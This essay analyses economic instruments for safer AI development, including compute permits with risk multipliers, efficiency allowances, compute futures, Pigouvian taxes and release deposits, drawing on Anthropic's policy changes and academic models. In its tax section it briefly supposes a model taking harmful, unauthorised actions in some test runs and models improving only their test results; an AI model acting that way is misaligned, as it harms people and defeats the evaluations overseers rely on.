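# Market-based and incentive instruments for safer AI development and deployment

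## Why AI developers may spend too little on safety, and what a regulator can do about it

Market-based instruments are rules that change what an action costs or earns and let firms choose how to respond. Examples include a tax on each tonne of a pollutant and a permit to emit a tonne, which the holder may sell. Governments have used such trading mainly for pollution and natural resources. In his 2023 law review article *Regulatory Trading*, Weisbach found it in nearly every branch of environmental law and in few other areas. The question is whether market-based instruments, or the more familiar rules that tell firms what to do, could give the companies that train and sell large AI models a reason to make them safer.

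The argument for intervening rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction and are therefore not reflected in its price. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on extra testing and safeguards before a release and prevent $50 million of expected harm. If the developer would bear only $4 million of that harm, through lost customers or lawsuits, doing the work would leave it $6 million worse off. A firm that considers only its own finances will skip the work, even though society as a whole would gain $40 million. The $10 million is an abatement cost, the amount a firm pays to reduce its harm or risk.

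Two features of AI widen the gap. First, much safety work produces knowledge that rivals can copy. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, counts this as a strength in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because a published safety method can spread through the whole industry. But the company that paid for the method keeps only part of the return. Second, testing takes time. If a developer holds a model back for six weeks of testing, its competitors can use that time to win its customers.

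Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat AI risk as a market failure and write the investor's side of it as a formula:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

The risk-adjusted value of an AI project (RAV) is the investor's expected return, E(X), minus a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is the spread of possible returns, σ(X), multiplied by the investor's dislike of uncertainty, λ. Harm to strangers affects neither term unless a court, a customer or a regulator turns it into a loss for the firm. In the example above, the calculation leaves out $46 million of the $50 million. Moreira Tomei and his co-authors think that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors can get firms to include some of that amount, though they do not claim that market forces alone would protect the public.

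### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provided a public example of this pressure in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of, say, helping someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic acknowledged in the early text that this scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February, dropped that pledge.

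Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason as a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but nobody gains by acting alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

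Anthropic's old pledge always allowed exceptions, as Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version widened this to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 still promises to delay models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still listed the appendix on competitors. The company therefore now promises to delay only when it would lose little by waiting or when its rivals carry the same burden.

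The episode is imperfect evidence about incentives because Anthropic was acting on a forecast and had not yet lost a market by being cautious. The policy describes the damaging race as something that "has not yet arisen". Competition was also only part of the explanation. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) cited a political climate hostile to regulation, tests too crude to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and future security requirements that no company could meet alone. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy if other developers did not adopt similar commitments.

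Williams and Freund point out that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any regulator that relies on developers to report how dangerous their own models are would have the same problem. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and ended up preferring the more candid new policy, but they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

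There is evidence on the other side. On 30 November 2026, the same month its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the model's training, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describe a hold on release. The shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening, so investors plainly did not punish the announcement. But this is weak evidence of how they view delays, because it is one morning's trading in a newly listed stock, after a weekend of rumours about a code-breaking discovery at the company.

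Amodei would explain this by what he calls the Race to the Top, in which good practice attracts staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and those companies then take an interest in it. He also grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and he wants legislation. A detail in Nolan's report suggests the limits of goodwill. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successor, but Anthropic, acting alone, will try 14 days.

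### What firms supply without a regulator

Firms buy some safety unprompted, because accidents cost them money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much they would buy in a mathematical model, without data from real companies. One provider sells access to a large language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency suffers the lost reputation or the penalty; the provider does not. Events run in four stages:

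1. The provider enters the market and chooses how much to invest in safety, which Tsoy measures as a number of training examples, n.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much further safety training, k, to buy for its own use.
4. The firms compete, each deciding how much to produce.

Tsoy solves the stages in reverse, since each party plans with the later ones in view. A firm's cost per unit of output, before the access fee, is

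c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect safety, and β describes how fast extra training reduces accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's examples, which fit the firm's task less well than the firm's own. The firm keeps buying until another example costs more than it saves. That happens when total safety investment, k + n^ρ, reaches

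K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

with λ the price of an example and A the profit that the firm gains when its unit cost falls by one. If the provider does more, the firm does less, but the total never drops.

Competition works through A. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, but the industry gains nothing when customers switch between agencies. Each agency therefore invests more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Suppose there are five agencies with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of substitutability, which runs from 0 to 1). By the formulas, a unit cost saving is worth about 1.17 to the agency that makes it and 0.5 to the industry, measured in units of one agency's output. Including customers' gain from lower prices, it is worth 1.25. In this case, the agencies invest far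 more than is best for the industry alone, but slightly less than is best for the industry and its customers together.

Adding competitors does not always increase safety. As the number of firms grows, each sells less and K shrinks. Total investment rises again only once there are so many firms that the provider, whose safety work serves all of them, takes over that work.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety. In the basic model it suffers no accident costs and profits from safety only because a safer model commands a higher fee. It has already spent the money when bargaining over the fee starts, and it gets only a share of the benefit. With flat subscription fees and equal bargaining power, it pays the whole cost and receives half the gain. In that case, if ρ is 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider invests a quarter of the amount that would maximise industry profit,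 so long as the firms still do some training themselves. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more investment, but the fees they negotiate separately do not raise that money.

Tsoy's results cover ordinary errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, that extra training data reduces predictably. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The main welfare measure also omits the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the main model has a single provider, so it leaves out the rivalry between developers that worried Anthropic. The analysis is mildly reassuring about a product like a travel chatbot, but not about a disaster that harms people who were never customers and costs more than the developer owns.

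Tsoy also considers several regulations, assuming perfect enforcement. A minimum safety level for the firms' products has no effect if the firms would have exceeded it anyway. A higher minimum raises investment, but a very strict one may lead firms to abandon the model or the provider to leave the market. Fines for accidents raise b, which increases investment but reduces profits. Subsidies lower the price of safety training at the government's expense. To work, they must go to the firms while the firms are still training, and to the provider once the firms have stopped.

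### The instruments

Fines, subsidies and minimum levels are part of a larger set of instruments, which differ mainly in how much the government lets the firm decide.

| Instrument | What the government sets | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | An action that firms must take or avoid, such as a test before every release | Details of execution |
| Technology standard | A named technique, or the performance that the best available technique achieves | Little in the first case, the technique in the second |
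| Performance standard | A result, such as a maximum rate of dangerous answers | The method |
| Tradable performance standard | An average result | Whether to beat it and sell credits, or miss it and buy them |
| Pigouvian tax | A price per unit, equal to the external harm that one more unit causes | How many units to cut |
| Tradable permits (cap-and-trade) | A total quantity | How many permits to use, buy or sell |
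| Subsidy | A payment for safety work or for a safe result | Whether to earn it |
| Liability | A duty to compensate victims after harm occurs | Which precautions to take |

Each of these instruments requires the regulator to observe something different. In Weisbach's factory example, an inspector who enforces a technology rule has to check whether the equipment is installed and running, while an inspector who enforces emissions trading has to measure emissions. For AI, checking that a developer runs a particular filter is much easier than measuring how much harm its model is likely to do.

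The instruments can also target a hazard at different stages. A chemical plant can stop using a toxic ingredient, or it can keep the ingredient and fit a scrubber to the chimney. Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons include containment by classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The model may still hold the knowledge, in which case a thief who copied the model would have it too. Prevention would mean not building the model, or building one that never acquires the knowledge, perhaps by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Prevention-first regulation tries to avoid a hazard at its source before relying on controls that contain it. A price can encourage either approach, depending on what it applies to. A developer can avoid a fine on dangerous answers with a good filter, whereas a charge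 on training applies before there is anything to filter.

### How trading lowers the cost of a limit

Weisbach explains permits with two factories, High and Low. Each emits 100 units of carbon dioxide, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 to 100. Cutting emissions costs High more than Low, but only the people who run the factories know how much more, so the government gives each factory the same limit of 50 units.

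Weisbach's example gives no prices. Suppose that Low's marginal abatement cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, starts at zero and rises by $2 with each unit cut, while High's rises by $6. When each has cut 50 units and still emits 50, cutting another would cost Low about $100, and High would save about $300 by cutting one unit less. Both gain if Low sells High a permit for any price between $100 and $300. Low then emits 49 units and High 51. They keep trading until another cut would cost each of them $150, at which point Low emits 25 units and High 75.

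| | High emits | Low emits | Total emissions | High's abatement cost | Low's abatement cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal limits | 50 | 50 | 100 | $7,500 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
| After trading | 75 | 25 | 100 | $1,875 | $5,625 | $7,500 |

The air is as clean as before, at three quarters of the cost. A tax of $150 a unit would produce the same split, because each factory would cut pollution as long as that cost less than paying the tax. But to hit the target with a tax, the government would have to work out the $150 figure, while with permits it only has to set the total amount of pollution and let the factories' trading determine the price.

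Trading saves money only if the two factories have different costs, and if the government knew those costs, it could assign 75 and 25 itself. Trading also needs measurable emissions, an active market and a public that does not object to the sale. Above all, the example assumes that a unit does the same harm whoever emits it, which is true of carbon dioxide because it mixes evenly through the atmosphere. Weisbach then replaces carbon dioxide with a chemical that kills plants and animals near the factory and is safe only up to 50 units in any one area. Limiting each factory to 50 units keeps both neighbourhoods safe. Trading leaves the total at 100 but exposes High's neighbours to 75 units, creating what environmental lawyers call a hot spot.

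For AI, High and Low would be two developers, and the unit would have to be something a regulator can count, such as compute, the computing operations used to train or run a model. The developer that found it more expensive to use less compute would buy permits from the other, whether or not it was the more careful of the two. If a developer with weak safeguards buys 25 units from one with strong safeguards, total compute stays the same but the expected harm goes up.

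## The case for tradable permits on computing power

Supporters of permits for AI first argue that compute can be measured. Nobody can measure the harm a model will do, but data centres already meter compute to bill customers. Cloud companies record its use down to the GPU-hour (one hour's work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains most large models). Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026) compares checking these records to measuring carbon at the smokestack. It argues that judging a model's content or abilities involves opinion, whereas compute is a physical quantity that an outsider can verify. The World Economic Forum, which published the article, describes Christoph as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School whose research covers tradable compute permits.

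Compute on this scale is also hard to hide, since it takes chips, buildings, water and electricity. Christoph cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030, roughly what Japan uses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists ways for governments to track compute. They could make cloud companies and developers report the compute used for training, keep an international register of AI chips, and monitor workloads by methods that protect customers' privacy. They could also enforce a cap by physically limiting how chips connect to one another.

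Computing records are harder to use for permits than the smokestack comparison suggests. Invoices list GPU-hours, but permits would cover operations, and the number of operations a chip performs in an hour depends on how fully the software uses it. The regulator would need a rule for converting GPU-hours into operations. Some leading developers also run their own data centres, so an inspector would have no outside seller's invoices to compare with their figures.

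### Christoph's scheme, step by step

The regulator would first decide which training runs are "high-stakes", using compute thresholds together with other signals of capability. Smaller runs would need no permit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points to compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and in California's Senate Bill 1047, which used one to define frontier models, though the governor vetoed the bill. The paper defends thresholds as one of the best available ways to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny. A threshold law uses compute to determine whether extra duties apply. Christoph's permit scheme would rely on compute more heavily, because every additional unit would cost money.

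The next step is to cap the total compute that all covered runs can use in a given period. Developers then obtain permits, which Christoph denominates in units of compute.

The number of permits a developer owes depends on its risk multiplier, which independent evaluators' findings raise or lower. A developer with strong safeguards and a low risk of misuse owes fewer permits per unit of compute than one with weak safeguards. Christoph hopes that firms would stop treating safety as a public-relations claim and would invest in evaluation, security and safeguards to lower their permit costs.

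He does not say when the evaluation would take place. A developer needs its permits before it trains a model, but evaluators cannot test the model until it exists. Evaluators could first set a provisional multiplier based on the developer's security, safeguards and earlier models. After they tested the finished model, the regulator would bill the developer or refund the difference. That would reward care during training, but it would also give the developer a reason to hide bad test results, the same problem Williams and Freund found in Anthropic's old thresholds. The evaluators would therefore need their own access to the model.

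Developers may trade the permits. Christoph expects trading to direct scarce compute to its most valuable uses and achieve compliance at the lowest cost, without detailed rules that go out of date as the technology changes. He relies on random audits and escalating penalties for enforcement. Inspectors would only need to make cheating more expensive than compliance, not watch every run as it happens.

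If the government auctions the permits, it also raises money. Christoph proposes spending it on auditors, evaluation facilities and other public-benefit safety work in countries that lack them. Groups of countries could agree to accept one another's audits, so that a careful developer would not have to repeat the same inspection.

### The arithmetic of a risk multiplier

Christoph gives no figures for the scheme. Suppose one permit costs $100,000 and covers 10^24 FLOP at a multiplier of 1. Two developers each use 400 times that much compute. Developer A has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5, while Developer B has weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5.

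| | Compute used | Multiplier | Permits owed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 400 units | 0.5 | 200 | $20 million |
| Developer B | 400 units | 1.5 | 600 | $60 million |
| Together | 800 units | | 800 | $80 million |

If either developer lowers its multiplier by 0.1, it owes 40 fewer permits and saves $4 million, so it will pay up to $4 million for safety work that earns the reduction. The developer in the previous section's first example stood to lose $6 million by doing extra testing. If that developer were the same size as these two and the testing also lowered its multiplier by 0.15, it would save $6 million on permits and break even. A reduction of 0.2 would leave it $2 million ahead.

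The saving grows with the amount of compute a developer uses. A developer that uses 40 units saves only $400,000 from the same reduction of 0.1, so the scheme puts most of its pressure on the largest users. That makes sense if the largest users run the greatest risks.

Nvidia's H100 chip performs around 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical peak. If training achieves 40% of that, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. On this rough calculation, the permits add about 4% to A's bill for compute and 11% to B's. The difference is worth some effort, but B could easily pay it and carry on as before. A tighter cap would raise both the permit price and the reward for safety.

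Audits have to be strict enough to protect that reward. If B hides 100 units of compute, it avoids buying 150 permits and saves $15 million. If auditors would catch it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed $150 million for cheating to lose money on average. If they would catch it one time in four, the penalty has to exceed $60 million.

The multiplier also deals with the hot spot that arises when a careless developer buys compute rights from a careful one. Suppose A, the careful developer, sells 25 permits to B, the careless one. Each unit of A's compute needs half a permit, so A must give up 50 units. B needs one and a half permits per unit, so it gains fewer than 17. Total compute falls by about 33 units, and if the multipliers are right, expected harm does not change.

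That condition matters more as safety improves. Suppose the regulator issues 800 permits and both developers eventually earn a multiplier of 0.5. The same permits now allow 800 / 0.5 = 1,600 units of compute, twice as much as before. If each unit carries half the standard risk, total risk is still equivalent to 800 standard units, and the industry has grown without becoming more dangerous. But if the evaluators were too generous and the true figure is 0.75, total risk is 1,600 × 0.75 = 1,200, 50% higher than before, and the regulator would still record full compliance.

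If evaluators assign a developer the multiplier m, and the true harm per unit of its compute is r, then one permit allows 1/m units of compute and therefore r/m of harm. The cap limits total harm only if m is at least r. Trading can make mistakes worse, because permits will tend to go to developers whose multipliers are too low. Each permit allows those developers more compute and so is worth more to them.

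Christoph describes the cap as a limit on compute, but a fixed number of permits no longer fixes the amount of compute once multipliers vary. If the regulator added a separate limit to hold compute at 800 units, and both multipliers were 0.5, the developers would need only 400 of the 800 permits. The permit price would fall to zero, removing the financial reward for a low multiplier. Issuing fewer permits as multipliers fall would work better, although the regulator would then be taking back part of what developers had gained by becoming safer.

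### Bank capital, and the limits Christoph concedes

Christoph compares his scheme with the rules on bank capital. A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its owners' money, or capital, which takes the first losses. Regulators require more capital for riskier loans. If the requirement is 8%, a $100 business loan with a risk weight of one needs $8 of capital, while a $100 mortgage with a risk weight of one half needs $4. The risk weight works like the multiplier in Christoph's scheme, and he says that bank regulators already face the same trade-offs between what they can measure, how firms game the rules and how to enforce them.

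The comparison supports him only in part. Bank capital stays in the bank and absorbs losses when loans go bad, but a permit fee goes to the government and pays for no damage unless the government sets it aside to do so. Bank regulators can also check their risk weights against long records of defaults. Even so, before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bought large amounts of mortgage-backed securities whose high credit ratings earned them low risk weights, and the losses were enormous. AI evaluators have no comparable record of disasters from which to calculate a multiplier.

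Christoph's conclusion that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all" depends, at the very least, on evaluators being able to tell which developer is more dangerous. If they mistakenly gave the multiplier of 0.5 to the more dangerous developer and 1.5 to the safer one, the safer developer would pay three times as much per unit of compute, and permits without risk weights would do less damage.

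Christoph acknowledges other weaknesses. "Compute is not harm", he writes, and he presents permits as one layer among several, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. Carbon markets took years to calibrate. Governments issued too many permits at first, and some of the offsets (credits for cuts made elsewhere) were doubtful. AI regulators would have trouble defining a high-stakes run, and developers might split their work to stay below the threshold. Governments might also use the monitoring system to surveil private research. Christoph regards these as design problems to solve, but he thinks the chance to solve them will last only two or three years, because reform will get harder as fewer companies control the most capable systems.

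### A permit scheme that rewards efficiency

In January 2026 Bornstein and Bedi proposed a cap-and-trade scheme for AI with a different purpose. They object to the industry's habit of improving models by making them larger, which uses a great deal of energy and prices out universities and small companies. Their permits, called AI Allowances, cover the electric power that large companies use to run models for customers. Training needs no allowance, because Bornstein and Bedi think a general cap on computation would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

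A public body would hand out the allowances free of charge each year by the formula

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computation the company performs, in FLOP. The benchmark is the power one FLOP should need. The assistance factor lets the public body reduce the allowance of a company that uses dirty energy, exceeded the previous year's limit or behaved as a monopolist. Companies may sell allowances they do not need or save them for later years.

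Suppose two companies each perform 100 units of computation, and the benchmark and the assistance factor are both 1, so each company receives 100 allowances. The efficient company needs only 0.8 of an allowance per unit, so it uses 80 and sells 20. The inefficient one needs 1.2 per unit, so it has to buy those 20. Bornstein and Bedi hope such sales would give small, efficient companies a new source of income.

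They support the scheme with a proof. A company chooses how many FLOP, x, to use, and its payoff is

u = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more compute, at a speed that depends on k. The second is the cost, with a as the price of one FLOP. The company does best at

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

When companies can sell unused compute rights at a price b per FLOP, the best choice becomes

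x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

This is always smaller, because a + b is greater than a. Each FLOP the company uses now costs it the price it could have sold the allowance for, as well as the electricity, even if it received the allowance for free. If k is 1 and the two prices are equal, the company uses 29% less compute. Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company with a large enough allowance ends up better off than it was without the scheme, because it can sell the surplus.

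The mathematics is correct, but it shows little more than that companies use less of something when its price rises. It assumes a positive price for allowances rather than deriving one from supply and demand. If companies received more allowances than they needed, the price would be zero and nobody would cut back. The proof also covers only a single year, in which each company's allowance stays fixed. Under the formula, a company that computes more this year can receive a larger allowance later, which weakens its reason to economise. The formula also sets no fixed total, so allowances can grow with the industry. In practice the scheme would work much like a tradable performance standard for energy efficiency.

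Neither the company's payoff nor the allowance formula accounts for harm. A request for help with a biological weapon takes no more electricity than a request for help with a tax return. A company could train a dangerous model without any allowances, run it efficiently and earn money by selling its surplus allowances. The scheme could also discourage some precautions. The classifiers that screen requests and answers use compute every time a customer uses the model, so a company could switch them off and sell the allowances this saves.

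The assistance factor could include a safety score, which would make the scheme more like Christoph's. A developer with a poor score would receive fewer free allowances but would pay no more than its rivals for each further unit of compute, whereas Christoph's multiplier changes the price of that unit.

### Selling permits or giving them away

Bornstein and Bedi want permits to be free because they fear "AI leakage", in which companies would move abroad to avoid paying for them. Christoph wants auctions. The choice affects who ends up with the money far more than it affects the incentive to be safe. Suppose the regulator gives Developers A and B from the earlier example 400 permits each. A needs 200 and sells the other 200 to B, which needs 600.

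| | Auction | 400 free permits each |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | Pays $20 million | Receives $20 million |
| Developer B | Pays $60 million | Pays $20 million |
| Government | Receives $80 million | Receives nothing |
| Gain from a multiplier 0.1 lower | $4 million | $4 million |

A is $40 million better off than B whether permits are given away or auctioned. A safer developer has more free permits left to sell or fewer to buy at auction, so the reward for safety is the same either way.

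Free permits are difficult to allocate. Bornstein and Bedi point out that an equal split would be awkward for a company with hundreds of millions of users, so they would link the allowance to past output. That rule is a strange one for safety, because it would give the most permits to whoever had trained the largest models, and companies that saw it coming would have a reason to train more beforehand. A newcomer would have to buy permits from its established rivals, which might refuse to sell. An auction avoids these problems and pays for the auditors, but it would face stronger opposition and give companies a stronger reason to leave.

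Governments could also require companies to buy permits before they build the hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) discusses an auction of such permits from "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries agree to limit how much compute and how many robots they produce. The state would pay the auction revenue to citizens as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a cap that limits growth to one doubling a year.

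In their economic model, Growiec and colleagues find that selling Plan A's permits amounts to a tax on compute and robots that funds a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would pay before the hardware is built and governments would closely monitor the zones where it may operate. However, their analysis is about inequality, and selling permits to the highest bidder does not favour careful developers. The permits would improve safety mainly by slowing the whole industry down.

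A cruder version would auction permits for a fixed number of training runs, perhaps three a year. The regulator would only have to prevent extra runs, not measure each one exactly. But the companies that expected the most profit would win, and they might not be the most careful. Each winner would also want to make its run as large as possible, because the permit would cost the same whatever the size. Risk weights could help with the first problem if the regulator divided each bid by the developer's multiplier. A $90 million bid from a developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would count as $60 million, and a $50 million bid from one with a multiplier of 0.5 would count as $100 million, so the safer developer would win.

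The regulator would need a separate limit on saved compute permits. A developer that saved its permits for three years could use them all to train a single model far larger than the regulator had in mind when it set the annual cap. Saving is less of a problem with carbon permits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate whether a factory emits it this year or next.

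### Could compute futures provide a price?

Trading works best when everyone can see prices, but compute currently has almost no public price. In August 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, asked for comments on contracts tied to the cost of compute. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On Listing Of Compute Derivatives* (2026), the agency noted that most sales are private deals between two parties and that prices are fragmented and opaque. The agency cited academic estimates of the gross flow of compute services ranging from $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or roughly 1.4% to 4.0% of US GDP.

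A futures contract fixes the price of something today for a later date. CME Group (2026), which runs the largest derivatives exchange, announced two such contracts with the data company Silicon Data. One would represent a month's rent of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other a month's rent of the newer B200, and both would follow an index of hourly rental prices. Developers could use them to lock in their costs. Transformer reports that lenders also want a better way to value the data centres they finance. McKinsey expects data centres worldwide to need nearly $7 trillion of capital by 2030.

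CME Group planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. Its chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the review was taking so long when the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). In September, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that approval would not come in time. By the end of October, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). Gupta argues in *AI compute has a governance problem* that the exchanges have moved faster than the governance such a market needs.

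A permit regulator could use a reliable futures price in place of the $2 rent assumed above. With it, the regulator could judge how much a given permit price would burden developers, and whether compute was likely to become cheap enough in the coming months to raise demand for permits. The regulator could not use it to find the right permit price, because rent reflects what compute is worth to its users and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

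The futures project also casts some doubt on the claim that compute is ready to trade like carbon. One tonne of carbon dioxide is the same as any other, but CME Group needs separate contracts for two chips from the same manufacturer, and the CFTC doubts that compute is standardised enough for a normal commodity market. A permit scheme could avoid this problem by counting operations instead of chip-hours, if inspectors could verify the count. The politics are less favourable, because the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, wants a futures market in the belief that America needs one to "win the AI race", and a cap on compute would work against that aim.

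## The case for taxes and deposits, and the economists who prefer staged testing

Under a tax, the government sets the price that trading would set under a permit system. The economist Arthur Pigou made the case for taxing harm that falls on others in 1920, using factory smoke as one example. Faivre and Cen (2026) apply his argument to AI in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They expect a taxed firm to do less of the taxed activity, switch to something less harmful, or raise its prices, which leads customers to buy less.

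In the first section's example, $10 million of testing could prevent $50 million of expected harm, but the developer would bear only $4 million of that harm. A Pigouvian tax would charge the developer for the other $46 million if it skipped the testing, so skipping would cost it $50 million, compared with $10 million for testing. If it found a $3 million method that worked as well, it would use that instead.

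Since nobody can meter expected harm, the government has to estimate it or tax something else that rises and falls with it.

### What should the tax fall on?

A tax makes developers more careful only if being careful lowers what they owe. Suppose two developers use the same amount of compute, earn the same revenue and sell the same number of tokens (the units of text by which companies bill for a model's work). One imposes $10 million of expected harm on outsiders and the other $50 million. Both would owe the same tax on compute, tokens or revenue, so the more dangerous developer would save nothing by adopting the safer one's precautions and could lower its tax only by shrinking its business.

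| Tax base | How a developer can lower its bill | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Train smaller models or run them less | Careful and careless developers pay the same rate |
| Tokens sold | Sell less or give shorter answers | Misses training and models that firms run for themselves |
| Revenue or profit | Earn less or move profits abroad | A dangerous model that earns little pays little |
| Assessed misalignment | Improve the model's behaviour, or only its test results | Depends on the quality of the test |
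| Risky uses | Refuse or restrict those uses | Misses theft and accidents elsewhere |

A sales tax on rented compute would apply to both training and everyday use. Faivre and Cen point out that large firms could avoid it by building their own data centres, unless the government also charged a per-unit tax on internal use. Electricity is easier to measure than compute, and Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Such a tax is a suitable response to the strain on local power supplies, but it does little for the safety of models, because a kilowatt-hour spent testing a model for dangerous abilities is taxed at the same rate as any other.

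Most supporters of token taxes have a different purpose. In the position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on each use of a model, collected at the point of sale, to protect government revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. The economists Korinek and Lockwood, whose work Faivre and Cen summarise, consider a token tax alongside taxes on compute, capital and AI services for much the same reason. At $1 per million tokens, the surcharge would add the same dollar to a million tokens of tax advice as to a million tokens of help with a cyberattack. It could also push large customers to develop models in-house, where no sale takes place.

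Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the risks of very large models, since such taxes fall on the firms that gain most from building at that scale. They concede that a profit tax does not put a price on any particular harm. It is easier to justify as a way to raise money. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. Tax offices and auditors already exist, and Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, whereas a filibuster can block most other bills.

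The two remaining tax bases are closer to the harm itself. One is misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims that its developer or user did not intend. Suppose evaluators found that a model took a harmful, unauthorised action in 2% of test runs, and the government charged $5 million per percentage point. Halving the rate would save the developer $5 million. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar idea, tax exemptions for systems that do well on safety benchmarks, and warn that firms might pass the tests without reducing the underlying risk much.

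A tax on risky uses might charge for each model that operates laboratory equipment or moves money without human approval. Faivre and Cen would tax close to the customer when harm grows with use, and close to the producer when the harm is hard to reverse. By that rule, a use tax fits careless automation better than the release of a model that could help build a weapon. They also doubt that governments should put a price on some harms. A tax on discrimination, for example, could suggest that some discrimination is acceptable as long as someone pays for it.

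Any "risk tax" on laboratories would run into what Sebastian Mallaby calls the AI trilemma. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode of that name that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. A high tax might calm the public but hinder the other two goals. The government could reduce this conflict by returning the revenue to the laboratories in proportion to their size. If the two developers above paid $10 million and $50 million and each got $30 million back, the safer one would gain $20 million and the other would lose $20 million, at no net cost to the industry. Among laboratories of similar size, the refund would halve the reward for improving if there were only two, since each gets back half of what it pays, but would leave nearly the full reward if there were many.

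### A deposit that the developer can lose

A government could also make a developer pay a deposit before releasing a model, as some shops do with bottles. The developer would get it back, with interest, if the model caused no serious incident within, say, three years.

Suppose the $10 million of testing in the first example reduces expected harm by $50 million because it cuts the probability of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. The developer would bear 8% of the damage, so testing would save it $4 million in expected losses and leave it $6 million worse off. If an accident would also make it forfeit a $120 million deposit, testing would save it another $6 million in expected losses, and it would break even. The deposit would have to be $920 million for the developer to bear the full $1 billion loss.

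A deposit is paid in advance, so unlike a fine or damages from a lawsuit, the money is available even if the company goes bankrupt. But careful developers have to tie up money too. If a firm could earn four percentage points more elsewhere, locking away $120 million for three years costs it $14.4 million, whether or not it does the testing. A large company can absorb that more easily than a new one.

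The rules would also have to define what counts as an incident and set out how to show that a particular model caused it. A developer with $120 million at stake has reason to keep quiet about an incident or blame someone else. If any incident forfeits the whole sum, the developer has nothing more to lose after the first, so a better scheme would increase the forfeit with the damage. Harm in the fourth year would cost the developer nothing under either version.

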